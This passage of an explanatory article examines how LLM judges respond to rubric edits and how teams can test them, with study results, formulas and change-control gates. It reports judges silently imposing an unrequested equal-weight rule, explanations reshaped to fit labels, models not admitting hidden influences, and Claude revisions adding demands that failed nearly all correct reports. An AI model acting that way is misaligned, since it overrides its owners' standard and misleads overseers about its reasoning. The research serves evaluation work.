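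Each trained judge still did better than the other on the data its own developers had made. The reason may be the rules, the material, or both, since DynaBench contains conversations and AdaptiveSafety mostly contains agents' actions. Feng and colleagues say that their results don't establish that AdaGuard can handle unfamiliar policies without further training. They also haven't tested which part of their data produced the gain, so the edited policies may explain only part of it.

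Without any special training, GPT-5.2 beat DynaGuard on both sets and AdaGuard on DynaBench. For a team that expects to revise its rubric often, a strong general model may be a safer choice than a judge trained on grades from an earlier rubric. A trained judge makes more sense if the larger model is too slow or expensive, and its training should include edited rules from the start.

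## How much of a verdict comes from the rubric text

A general-purpose judge hasn't been trained on grades from the old rubric, but much of its verdict can still come from what it learned in training about good writing. Editing a definition in the rubric changes only the part of the verdict that depends on that definition. One way to estimate that part is to give a judge more and more of the rubric and see how its scores change.

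### From no prompt to a full rubric

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared four levels of instruction. At the lowest level they did not ask for a grade at all. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] / n)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave a token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. An answer with low perplexity resembles what the model would have written.

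At the second level, the judge received a generic prompt for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The third level added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it. The judge was already instructed to base every decision on the rubric at this level, although the rubric was only a name. The fourth level added a definition (for Logicality, how well a story obeys common sense) and a description of each score.

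The researchers used eight datasets in which people had scored answers on a total of 34 criteria. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
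| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

On average, adding the name raised the correlation from about 0.30 to 0.34, and adding the rest of the rubric raised it to 0.36. For GPT-4 Turbo, the definition and score descriptions added almost nothing. Phi-3 did worse with them. Similarly, Mistral-7B did better when Halterman and Keith deleted the one-sentence definitions it was given.

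The effect also depended on the type of criterion.

| Type | Example | Effect of the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether a summary is fluent | Little gain over a generic prompt |
| Relevance | Whether legal advice contains irrelevant information | Little gain over a generic prompt |
| Integrity | Whether a mathematical solution is correct | Limited, with the judge's own ability mattering more |
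| Engagement | Whether a story contains a surprise | The largest gain |

For content criteria, perplexity had a higher correlation than prompting (0.51 compared with 0.44). For fluency, the correlation stayed between 0.310 and 0.314 at all three levels of prompting. On the two story datasets, which include unusual criteria such as surprise and empathy, the full rubric raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. The rubric text seems to help most when a judge has not already learned a fixed meaning for the criterion.

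Some criteria differ greatly from these averages. The correlation for harmlessness rose from 0.749 with the name to 0.928 with the full rubric, while the correlation for insightfulness fell from 0.444 to 0.339. The harmlessness result may rest on very few answers, because perplexity matched the human scores on it perfectly, which would be unlikely in a large sample.

The judges may have used the definitions even though the correlation rose only slightly. If the full rubric had made a judge lower every score by one point, the correlation would be the same. The definitions were also mostly what a reader would expect from the names. A judge that sees only "Logicality" will probably look for common sense anyway, so the definition adds little. It would add much more if the rubric's owners redefined the word in an unexpected way. Murugadoss and colleagues did not test this, and leave instructions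 that contradict a judge's prior views to future work.

The older judges came nearly as close to the human scores with only a criterion's name as with the full rubric, so a run without the rubric is a useful control. However, the newer models in the protest experiment clearly responded to competing definitions.

### Finding a criterion inside a model and pushing on it

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked inside 25 open-weight models while the models scored English essays from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and ranged from 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters.

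As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Decoding something from activations means finding a formula that uses them to predict it. The researchers first did this for the overall scores that human raters had given to 75 responses. They fitted the formula to all but one of the responses in a task, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every response.

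They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average score. At the best layer, it averaged 0.773 for the longest essays and 0.432 for short answers. The activations therefore contained information about quality, but the model may not use it when it writes a score.

To find individual criteria, the researchers took 26 good responses and had another model make each one worse on one criterion at a time. For grammar, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". They then calculated a direction for each criterion:

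direction = average activations for the originals − average activations for the worsened versions

The grammar direction is the pattern of higher and lower numbers that distinguishes good grammar from bad. Different criteria had partly separate directions in the two longer tasks, but the grammar and spelling directions were indistinguishable in the short-answer task.

Steering means adding such a pattern to the activations while the model grades an essay:

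steered activations = activations + α × s × d

Here d is the direction scaled to a length of 1, s is the usual size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength, from 0.05 to 0.5. If a model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

Adding a direction had nearly the same effect on the score whether or not it matched the criterion being judged. For five of the six criteria, adding the criterion's own direction raised the score by an average of 0.168 to 0.359 points, on scales that run to 5 or 6. But the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points, or 1.74% of its effect. For the four criteria that the researchers could measure most reliably, the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of ten comparisons.

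The sixth criterion, the relevance of an essay's argument, had one of the most distinct directions, but pushing along it had no detectable effect on the score.

Imprecise directions could hide some control over individual criteria. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction raised the score by 0.670 points and the others by 0.605, a larger but still modest advantage of about 8%. When the researchers removed the component that all the directions in a task shared, the remainder no longer raised the score.

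The design may exaggerate the result because the models gave each essay a single overall score. Better grammar should raise an overall score even when the essay's main fault is its vocabulary. This effect is limited because the essays were good apart from the fault added to them. Still, separate scores for each criterion would be a better test.

Huang and colleagues also point out that human ratings of different criteria tend to rise and fall together. A rater who likes an essay may be generous about both its grammar and its vocabulary, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. The models may have reproduced this pattern from human judgments instead of merging criteria that people keep separate. The researchers had only overall human scores for the 75 responses, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

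### How an overall impression could absorb an edit

If a judge's verdict on "concise" depends mostly on whether the answer seems good, redefining the word may not change the verdict, because the answer seems just as good as before. Such a judge would pass a well-written 300-word answer and fail a clumsy one under either definition.

The steering results make this plausible but don't prove it. Huang and colleagues changed the models' activations without editing any criteria. The models were also weak judges, with a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores. The seven that agreed best with people showed the same lack of separate control, but all 25 models were small and lacked the instruction training that most judges have.

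The effect probably also varies by criterion. Whether a text describes a labour strike has little to do with how good the text is, so a judge can't easily substitute its overall impression for the rule. That substitution is easier with "concise", "coherent" and "well organized", which are closer to general praise. For these criteria, an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that the judge is still applying the old definition.

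### A rubric that supports either answer

A rubric can also leave part of the verdict to the judge by not specifying what to do when criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives one short recommendation.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
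|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30. Under the second, the scores are reversed. More generally, if A's two criteria each have weight w, B's each have weight 0.5 − w, and the difference is:

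A's score − B's score = 2w − 2(0.5 − w) = 4w − 1

A wins if w is above 0.25 and B wins if it is below. The rubric gives no weights, so even a judge that marks every criterion correctly has no basis for choosing a winner.

Six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off, compared pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. When asked which answer was better overall, they picked a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts, although they could have called a tie.

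GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model with reasoning turned on, was more careful. The researchers did not tell it how to resolve conflicts, but let it explain its verdict and answer that the rubric did not determine a winner. It still picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and the table shows that it was mostly counting criteria.

| Criteria favouring each answer | Cases | Picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
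| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

Whenever one answer led on more criteria and GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner, it picked that answer. Counting criteria is a reasonable way to settle a conflict, but it gives every criterion equal weight, which the rubric's owners had not asked for. In 119 of the 176 cases, the model gave no reason for resolving the conflict as it did, so someone reading the verdict could not tell that the judge had added a rule.

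### Filling a gap and breaking a rule

The researchers also tested a prompt that does determine the verdict. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to declare the result undetermined, and the prompt banned weights, priorities and majority votes. To rule out misreading of the answers, the researchers replaced them with a list showing which answer each criterion favoured.

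The six models without reasoning still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, although they made no mistakes when the criteria agreed or were all equal. The researchers then repeated the test with the two answers swapped. Across the six models, a model chose the same answer both times in 577 cases, and every one of those choices followed the banned majority vote. Many other violations depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, the worst model, picked the first answer in both runs for 766 pairs.

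Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. With reasoning turned on, three models, two of them from the original six, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on similar lists. GPT-6.1-sol made no such errors in 400 conflicts, even when it had to assess the answers itself.

The best evidence that a clause can change verdicts comes from MultiPref, a collection of answers that people compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol was given the human verdicts on each criterion, and only the instructions for combining them varied. Without a rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 36 of 45 cases and gave a reason each time. With the rule, the judge followed it in all 46 cases, picking no winner. Adding the rule is close to a real edit that adds a clause to a rubric.

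After a rubric is edited, a judge that repeats its old verdict may be contradicting the new rubric or deciding a case the new rubric leaves open. Suppose the travel rubric once told the judge to prefer the shorter answer when criteria conflict, and its owners delete that line. The new rubric then supports either answer, so the item isn't discordant, and a judge that still picks B, the shorter answer, hasn't violated it. If the owners instead replace the line with a clear instruction to prefer the answer with more options, picking B contradicts that instruction and is an old-rule verdict.

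In the first case, the owners have to decide what they want and add it to the rubric. In the second, the rubric is already clear, so they need to change the rest of the prompt or the judge. Deleting a clause may have no visible effect if the judge's default matches it. For example, a judge may keep counting criteria after a team removes the instruction to count them.

From the final verdict alone, a judge can also seem to break a rule when it has only assessed the answers differently from human raters. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. In all 16, its own verdicts on the criteria favoured one answer without conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to its own assessment.

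People's assessments differ just as much. The researchers used a formula, with no language model, to apply the same rule to 2,707 MultiPref comparisons. When the formula used a rater's own criterion scores, its result differed from that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When it used the average scores of the other three raters, its result differed 28.8% of the time.

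## Testing a judge after a rubric edit

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a judge has followed a rubric edit, because most edits change the correct verdict on only a small share of answers. A better test focuses on those answers and has the judge grade each one several times with different prompts. The steps below draw on the experiments with reversed criteria, reversed scales and competing definitions of protest, and on recent work on maintaining judges. No published study appears to have tried the whole procedure on a revised rubric.

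### Predict the changes and label both ways

Before running the judge, the team writes down which verdicts the edit should change and in which direction. For the "concise" rubric, only long answers without repetition and short answers with repetition should get new verdicts. This takes a few minutes and may show that the rubric's owners disagree about what they changed.

Experts then label a set of answers under both rubrics. People can also keep applying an old rubric after it changes, so it is safer to have different experts label each version. If experts disagree about an answer under the new rubric, the team should exclude that answer from the test, since the rubric doesn't settle which label the judge should give.

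Labelling takes the most work, but there is no good way to avoid it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either expert-confirmed labels or varied phrasings of the instruction. It recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers on each line of a checklist.

Test cases written by a model are a poor substitute for real ones. Asgari and colleagues had a model write 72 security reports, with intended verdicts, to test a rubric that a model had also written. A judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round, but only 5.6% of the correct real reports passed under the rubric. The model had written its "good" reports to the same excessive standard as the rubric. Revising the rubric once, based on 36 labelled reports, raised the pass rate for correct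 reports to over 80%.

Discordant items are often rare, so the team should look for them instead of sampling at random. For example, a program can find answers of 100 words or more, and the experts can check them for repetition. The team shouldn't choose the answers on which the judge changed its verdict, because the failures to apply the edit are among the answers whose verdicts stayed the same.

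Many teams keep a set of labelled cases for testing new versions of a system. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one for eligibility rules, which checks that a rewritten rule hasn't broken cases that used to come out right. When the policy itself changes, however, some of the stored labels become wrong, and unless someone updates them, the test penalizes a judge for following the edit. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends keeping versions of the labels, auditing them again, and deciding whether each disagreement comes from a wrong label, an unclear guideline or the judge.

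### Run the judge five times

The judge grades the same answers in five runs that differ only in their rubric text. Any graded examples that contradict the new rubric should be removed before the first run.

| Run | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Old rubric | The judge never applied the old definition to these answers |
| New rubric | None by itself, since this is the main measurement |
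| Paraphrase of the new rubric | The verdict depends on the wording rather than the rule |
| No rubric, only the criterion's name | The verdict comes from the judge's prior reading |
| New rubric again | The verdict varies at random |

A test of a rubric edit needs to run the judge under both the old and new rubrics and check whether each verdict is correct. The old rubric is easy to leave out because nobody plans to use it again. But suppose the old rubric set a 100-word limit, and the judge passes a 300-word answer under the new one. If it also passed that answer under the old rubric, it was never applying the limit, and the pass is no evidence that it followed the edit. Counting changed verdicts, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* did for reversed criteria, isn't enough, because a judge can change its verdict and be wrong both times.

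If the judge fails the 300-word answer under one wording of the new rubric and passes it under the other, the cause may be a phrase that the team can fix. This run also gives the paraphrase floor, as in the protest experiment.

In the run without a rubric, the judge receives only the question "Is this answer concise?" If it still fails the 300-word answer, the everyday meaning of "concise" is enough to explain the failure. If it passes the answer without a rubric but fails it with the new one, the everyday meaning is an unlikely cause. The new rubric may be confusing, or another line in it may still mention length. If the judge was trained on labels from the old rubric, this run can't show whether a failure comes from the everyday meaning or from those labels, because both influenced the model's weights. Testing the same model from before that training would help.

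The team runs the new rubric a second time to measure the repeat floor, which is how much the judge's scores differ between identical runs. The team then subtracts this floor from the other differences, as with the reversed scales. *Agreement Without Alignment* found run-to-run disagreement near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna when they scored news summaries. With a judge as variable as GPT-6 Luna, the team needs to repeat every prompt several times.

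It is best to report these comparisons separately, because the team could not tell from a single reliability figure whether to repeat the grading or rewrite the criterion. In their audit of rubrics, Roy and colleagues measure repeat runs and paraphrases separately and also compare judges with and without the rubric.

If the verdicts without a rubric match the old rule, the team can rerun the test with a neutral name for the new definition, such as "criterion 4". If the errors then disappear, the familiar name was causing them. If they remain, the judge may be bad at spotting repetition. When the judge compares two answers, every run needs to present them in both orders, since order effects can look exactly like continued use of the old criterion.

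### A calculation with invented numbers

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 answers labeled pass or fail, and a rubric edit changes the correct verdict on 60 of them. Under the new rubric, the judge is right on 95% of the other 940 answers and on 30 of the 60 whose correct verdict changed.

overall accuracy = (0.95 × 940 + 30) / 1,000 = 92.3%

A judge that fully followed the edit would score 95%. The difference is only 2.7 points, even though the judge gave the old-rule verdict on half of the answers that the edit affects. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 38% to 62%.

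A random audit of 100 answers would contain about six discordant ones. If the judge got three of them wrong, the interval would run from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be much use. The audit would find about eight errors in total, compared with five for a judge that followed the edit, and a difference that small often arises by chance. Even a random sample of 1,000 answers gives only the 60 discordant ones in the example. To halve the width of the interval those 60 give, the team would need about 240 discordant answers, which would take a random sample of about 4,000.

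Oversampling solves this problem but makes the overall accuracy misleading. If half the test answers were discordant, the same judge would score 72.5%. The team should therefore report the two groups separately and weight them by their real shares if it needs a single figure:

0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 50% = 92.3%

Asgari and colleagues similarly warn about tests that contain mostly flawed outputs. One of their rubrics passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a set that was 90% flawed, its accuracy would be 89%, even though it rejected nearly all correct reports.

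With pass-or-fail grading, any error on a discordant item matches the old rule's verdict, whatever caused the error. The 30 errors in the invented example therefore do not prove that the judge applied the old rule 30 times.

The 5% error rate on the other answers provides a baseline. At that rate, the judge would make about three errors on 60 items, so 30 errors need another explanation. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often the old rule is responsible. Suppose the judge applies the old rule to a share s of the discordant items and the new rule to the rest, and makes ordinary errors at rate e in both cases. Then:

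share of old-rule verdicts = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

s = (share of old-rule verdicts − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, s is (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 50%. The correction changes nothing here because the two kinds of ordinary error cancel out. The correction matters more when the judge makes fewer errors. If the judge got 10 of the 60 wrong, the share of old-rule verdicts would be 16.7%, but s would be only about 13%. If it got three wrong, s would be zero.

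The baseline assumes, often wrongly, that discordant items are no harder than the others. An edit moves the boundary between passing and failing, and answers near that boundary tend to be harder to judge. The 5% figure may come mostly from answers that are obviously fine or obviously bad. A better baseline would use answers that require the same skill to judge but whose correct verdict stays the same, such as long answers with subtle repetition, which fail under both definitions of "concise".

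The direction of the errors also matters. If all 30 are wrongly failed answers, the judge may just be strict. A strict judge should also fail many answers that deserve a pass under both rubrics. If it rarely does, strictness is a poor explanation. Many edits change verdicts in only one direction, so answers whose correct verdict stayed the same may be the only way to check this.

### Criteria that nobody edited

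If a judge grades all the criteria in one call, editing one can also affect its verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls this rubric interference and measures it by comparing a criterion graded alone with the same criterion graded in a full list, comparing shorter and longer lists, shuffling the order of the criteria, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

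On the health conversations in HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in the full list, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. If each of ten criteria had an independent 88.7% chance of keeping its verdict, all ten would do so about 30% of the time. Random variation explains much less of the change, because the models' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time on repeat runs. By the same calculation, that would leave about 82% of ten-item lists unchanged.

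Asgari and colleagues found almost no interference. When they graded the same check in shorter and longer checklists, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed, compared with 0% to 3.2% when they repeated the same rubric. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is newer than Qwen3-32B, and many of their checks asked about facts in a short report. Either difference could explain the result. A team should therefore measure interference with its own judge instead of assuming it is large or negligible.

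Interference can also improve verdicts. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. A good explanation named facts that would get the request approved if they changed. When the researchers also asked one judge, in the same prompt, whether the explanation named such facts, its general quality rating had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would rank a random good explanation above a random bad one about 94% of the time. When they asked only about quality, the AUROC fell to 0.89. Deleting one criterion could therefore make a judge worse at applying another that hasn't changed.

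None of these experiments reworded one criterion and left the rest alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about a typical edit. The team can easily check its own edit, because the five runs already contain the data. It compares the verdicts on each unedited criterion under the old and new rubrics, then subtracts the difference between the two runs with the new rubric. If a clear difference remains, the team can have the judge grade each criterion in a separate call. This costs more and isn't always more accurate, since a related criterion sometimes provides useful context.

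Testing the judge on the original benchmark isn't enough. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that rubric edits can pass benchmark validation and still reduce accuracy elsewhere by up to 27.9%.

### Gates for changes to the rubric

Sometimes a revised rubric doesn't match what its owners want, especially if a model wrote the revision. The tests so far do not check for this. Asgari and colleagues propose change-control gates, which are rules for accepting or rejecting rubric revisions, similar to code review in software development.

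They tested the gates on rubric revisions by Claude models, which had instructions to look for ambiguities and gaps but no human labels. Each chain of successive revisions began with one rubric, with 12 chains for reports on invented cloud-computing environments and 8 for texts that people had labelled. The models often changed the standard while trying to clarify it. Starting from a handwritten rubric, Claude Opus 5.5 added requirements such as advice on fixing each problem. In one chain, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% after four rounds.

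Another rubric, which a model had revised using labelled examples, failed in the opposite way. It included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the environment. In nearly every environment, Opus deleted this question as vague. The rubric had originally caught every report with an omission that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated, but in one chain it ended up catching only 8.3% of them.

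One of the gates measures what each check contributes. An output passes only if it passes every check, so several checks can fail the same output. The researchers divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. In this case, it reduces to a simple formula:

share for each failed check = 1 / number of checks that the output failed

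Checks that fail the same report split the credit equally if the report is flawed, or the blame if it is correct. In one environment, three checks in the revised rubric each failed all three correct reports, so each check received a third of the blame for each report, which adds up to one report. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed report, because deleting it would let that report pass.

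The table shows how the gates performed on the ten chains of cloud reports where the models could do more than delete or merge checks.

| Gate | Rule | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Accept the revision if, on labelled reports, it loses at most one correct pass, at most one catch and no unanticipated omission | Both rounds of revision in 9 of 10 chains | A revision that changed no labelled case but cut correct passes elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
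| Provenance | Freeze checks that came from people or labels, and reject new checks that fail over half of all reports | Every attempt to remove the open question about omissions | New checks that failed fewer reports, which cut correct passes to 83.3% in one chain |
| Shapley | Reject deletions that lose a unique catch, additions that fail a correct report, and rewrites that do either | Most added demands, keeping correct passes at 83.3% or more with the handwritten rubric | Deletion of the open question, after which the rubric caught only 25% to 50% of unanticipated omissions |
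| Combined | Apply the provenance and Shapley rules together | Both kinds of damage in nearly every chain | A rewritten check that the software mistook for a new one, which cut correct passes from 75.0% to 58.3% |

The Shapley gate failed because each environment had only one labelled report with an unanticipated omission. To test the gate fairly, the researchers hid that report's label when they graded it, which removed the only evidence that the open question was needed. They recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw in every environment. The same reasoning applies to discordant items, since a check looks unnecessary if no item in the test set depends on it.

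The results on human-labelled texts were more mixed. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries based on source texts. The table gives the share of correct texts that passed after two rounds of revision by Opus.

| Starting checklist | At the start | No gate | Regression | Provenance | Shapley | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, taught from labels | 78.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 68.6% |
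| RAGTruth, taught from labels | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.4% | 53.6% | 58.9% | 71.4% |
| RAGTruth, taught from labels, fixed number of checks | 71.4% | 51.8% | 71.4% | 53.6% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| RAGTruth, written by a model | 42.9% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The regression gate accepted a harmful revision on SummEdits because the revision lost only one correct summary on the labelled examples. Those same examples had been used to set the checklist's standard, so they were a weak test of how the revision would perform on other summaries. The combined gate did best on SummEdits but recovered only about half of the loss.

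The third row shows a drawback of freezing checks. The Shapley gate alone accepted some helpful rewrites and finished well above the starting rate, with more flawed texts caught, but the combined gate blocked those improvements. In the last row, a model had written the original checklist, so there were no checks from people or labels to freeze, and the combined gate was no better than no gate.

Asgari and colleagues also regraded some of the cloud rubrics with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The judges agreed on at least 97% of individual checks, and with the combined gate, every measure stayed within six points of that judge's starting value. This suggests that a gate doesn't depend much on which Claude model applies the rubric, though the result may not hold for judges from other companies.

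These gates are designed to preserve a standard, so they can block an intentional change to it. Without adjustment, the provenance gate would block the new definition of "concise" because the edit changes a check that people wrote. The regression gate would treat a pass for the 300-word answer as an error because the stored label is still "fail". The owners therefore have to update the affected labels and unfreeze the criterion before using either gate.

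Even with correct labels, the regression gate can't detect a judge that ignores the edit. If the judge gives the same verdicts under both rubrics, its performance doesn't drop, so the revision passes. A gate for intended edits needs a further condition, such as a minimum share of discordant items on which the judge gives the new verdict. The team should also limit how many verdicts may change on items whose correct verdict is the same under both rubrics.

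### What written reasons can reveal

If the judge fails the 300-word answer and writes that it is "too long to be concise", that explanation points to the old reading, which the verdict alone does not. Such explanations are worth collecting and sorting by the rule they mention, but they may have little to do with what produced the verdicts.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges on pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from older software. They showed the same pair with no labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with badges that sounded credible but carried no information. To see whether the labels influenced the explanations, they also examined cases in which the verdict stayed the same but its explanation changed. They report that the judges often changed their explanations to fit the labels.

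A new definition in a rubric could affect explanations in a similar way. A judge that dislikes long answers might fail one for its length but explain the verdict in the rubric's new terms, claiming that the answer repeats itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It inserted hints into models' reasoning and then asked the models why their answers lacked an item they would normally include. The models tended not to admit the hint's influence.

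A judge's explanations can also vary when its scores barely do. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a different, specific rationale for each research proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, so anyone who read only the rationales would have thought the judge was working normally. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, the number it found did distinguish flawed proposals from clean ones.

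A judge's explanation can match its score even when the score is unreliable. The study of rubric interference describes an answer that Qwen3-14B scored 3 out of 5 for factuality when it graded that criterion alone. The model wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation. When it graded three criteria together, it gave the same answer 2 out of 5 for factuality and wrote that there was no factual evidence at all. Each explanation matches its score, so reading only one would not reveal that the score changed when the criteria were graded together.

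An explanation that states the old rule is therefore more informative than one that states the new rule, which may only repeat the prompt, because it gives the team something specific to test. The team can test whether the judge still applies the old rule by shortening the 300-word answer to 90 words without adding any repetition. The answer should still pass under the new rubric. If the judge changes its verdict from fail to pass, length probably affected the verdict, regardless of the explanation. The team should try this on several answers, because shortening a text can change more than its length.

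The judge can also collect evidence before it chooses a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then froze the notes and had the judges score the summaries using only those notes. They report that this made the judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. For the "concise" rubric, the judge could quote each pair of passages that make the same point. If it finds none but still fails the answer, the team can see the contradiction without trusting the judge's explanation.

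### What to do if the judge fails

The runs suggest which remedy to try first.

| Result on the discordant items | First remedy |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the new rubric works much better | Reword the criterion |
| The errors match the verdicts without a rubric, and a neutral name removes them | Rename the criterion |
| The errors appear only when old examples are in the prompt | Regrade or remove the examples |
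| The errors remain in every version of the prompt | Change the judge or retrain it |

Rewording is the easiest remedy, but the team needs expert labels to tell whether it has worked. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a method that needs no labels. A model rewrote the clauses on which five judges disagreed most and, as a control, an equal number of other clauses. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised a standard measure of agreement among the judges by 0.069, while the control had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not measurably change. If all five judges apply the everyday meaning of "concise" instead of the rubric's, they can agree on a reworded criterion and still all be wrong.

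If the judge still counts length after the rubric explicitly excludes it, the team can rename the criterion. A new name may confuse people who compare scores over time, but scores from before and after the edit wouldn't measure the same thing even under the old name.

Examples graded under the old rubric are a risk even with a strong judge. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites a study by Camassa and Shiller in which models stopped following an instruction after repeated examples that contradicted it. Scores on standard capability tests poorly predicted which models would do this.

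Changing the judge introduces a new source of error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested three upgrades within the same model families on a fixed set of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Upgrading to Mistral-Small 3.2 changed 59% of the selections for the top 30%. The paper proposes an audit of about 200 calls on items of known quality. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed by more than random variation, the team should rescore the old items. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores.

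The researchers set the thresholds for this audit after seeing some of their data, though the audit also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models. If the judge changes along with the rubric, the new judge should also grade with the old rubric first, to separate the effects of the two changes.

If the judge learned the old rule from its training labels and no other judge is suitable, the team may have to retrain it, preferably on the same answers labeled under different rules. With any remedy, the team should hold back some discordant items for a final test. After several rounds of rewording, a judge may do well on the 60 answers the team has been studying and still fail on similar answers the team hasn't tested.
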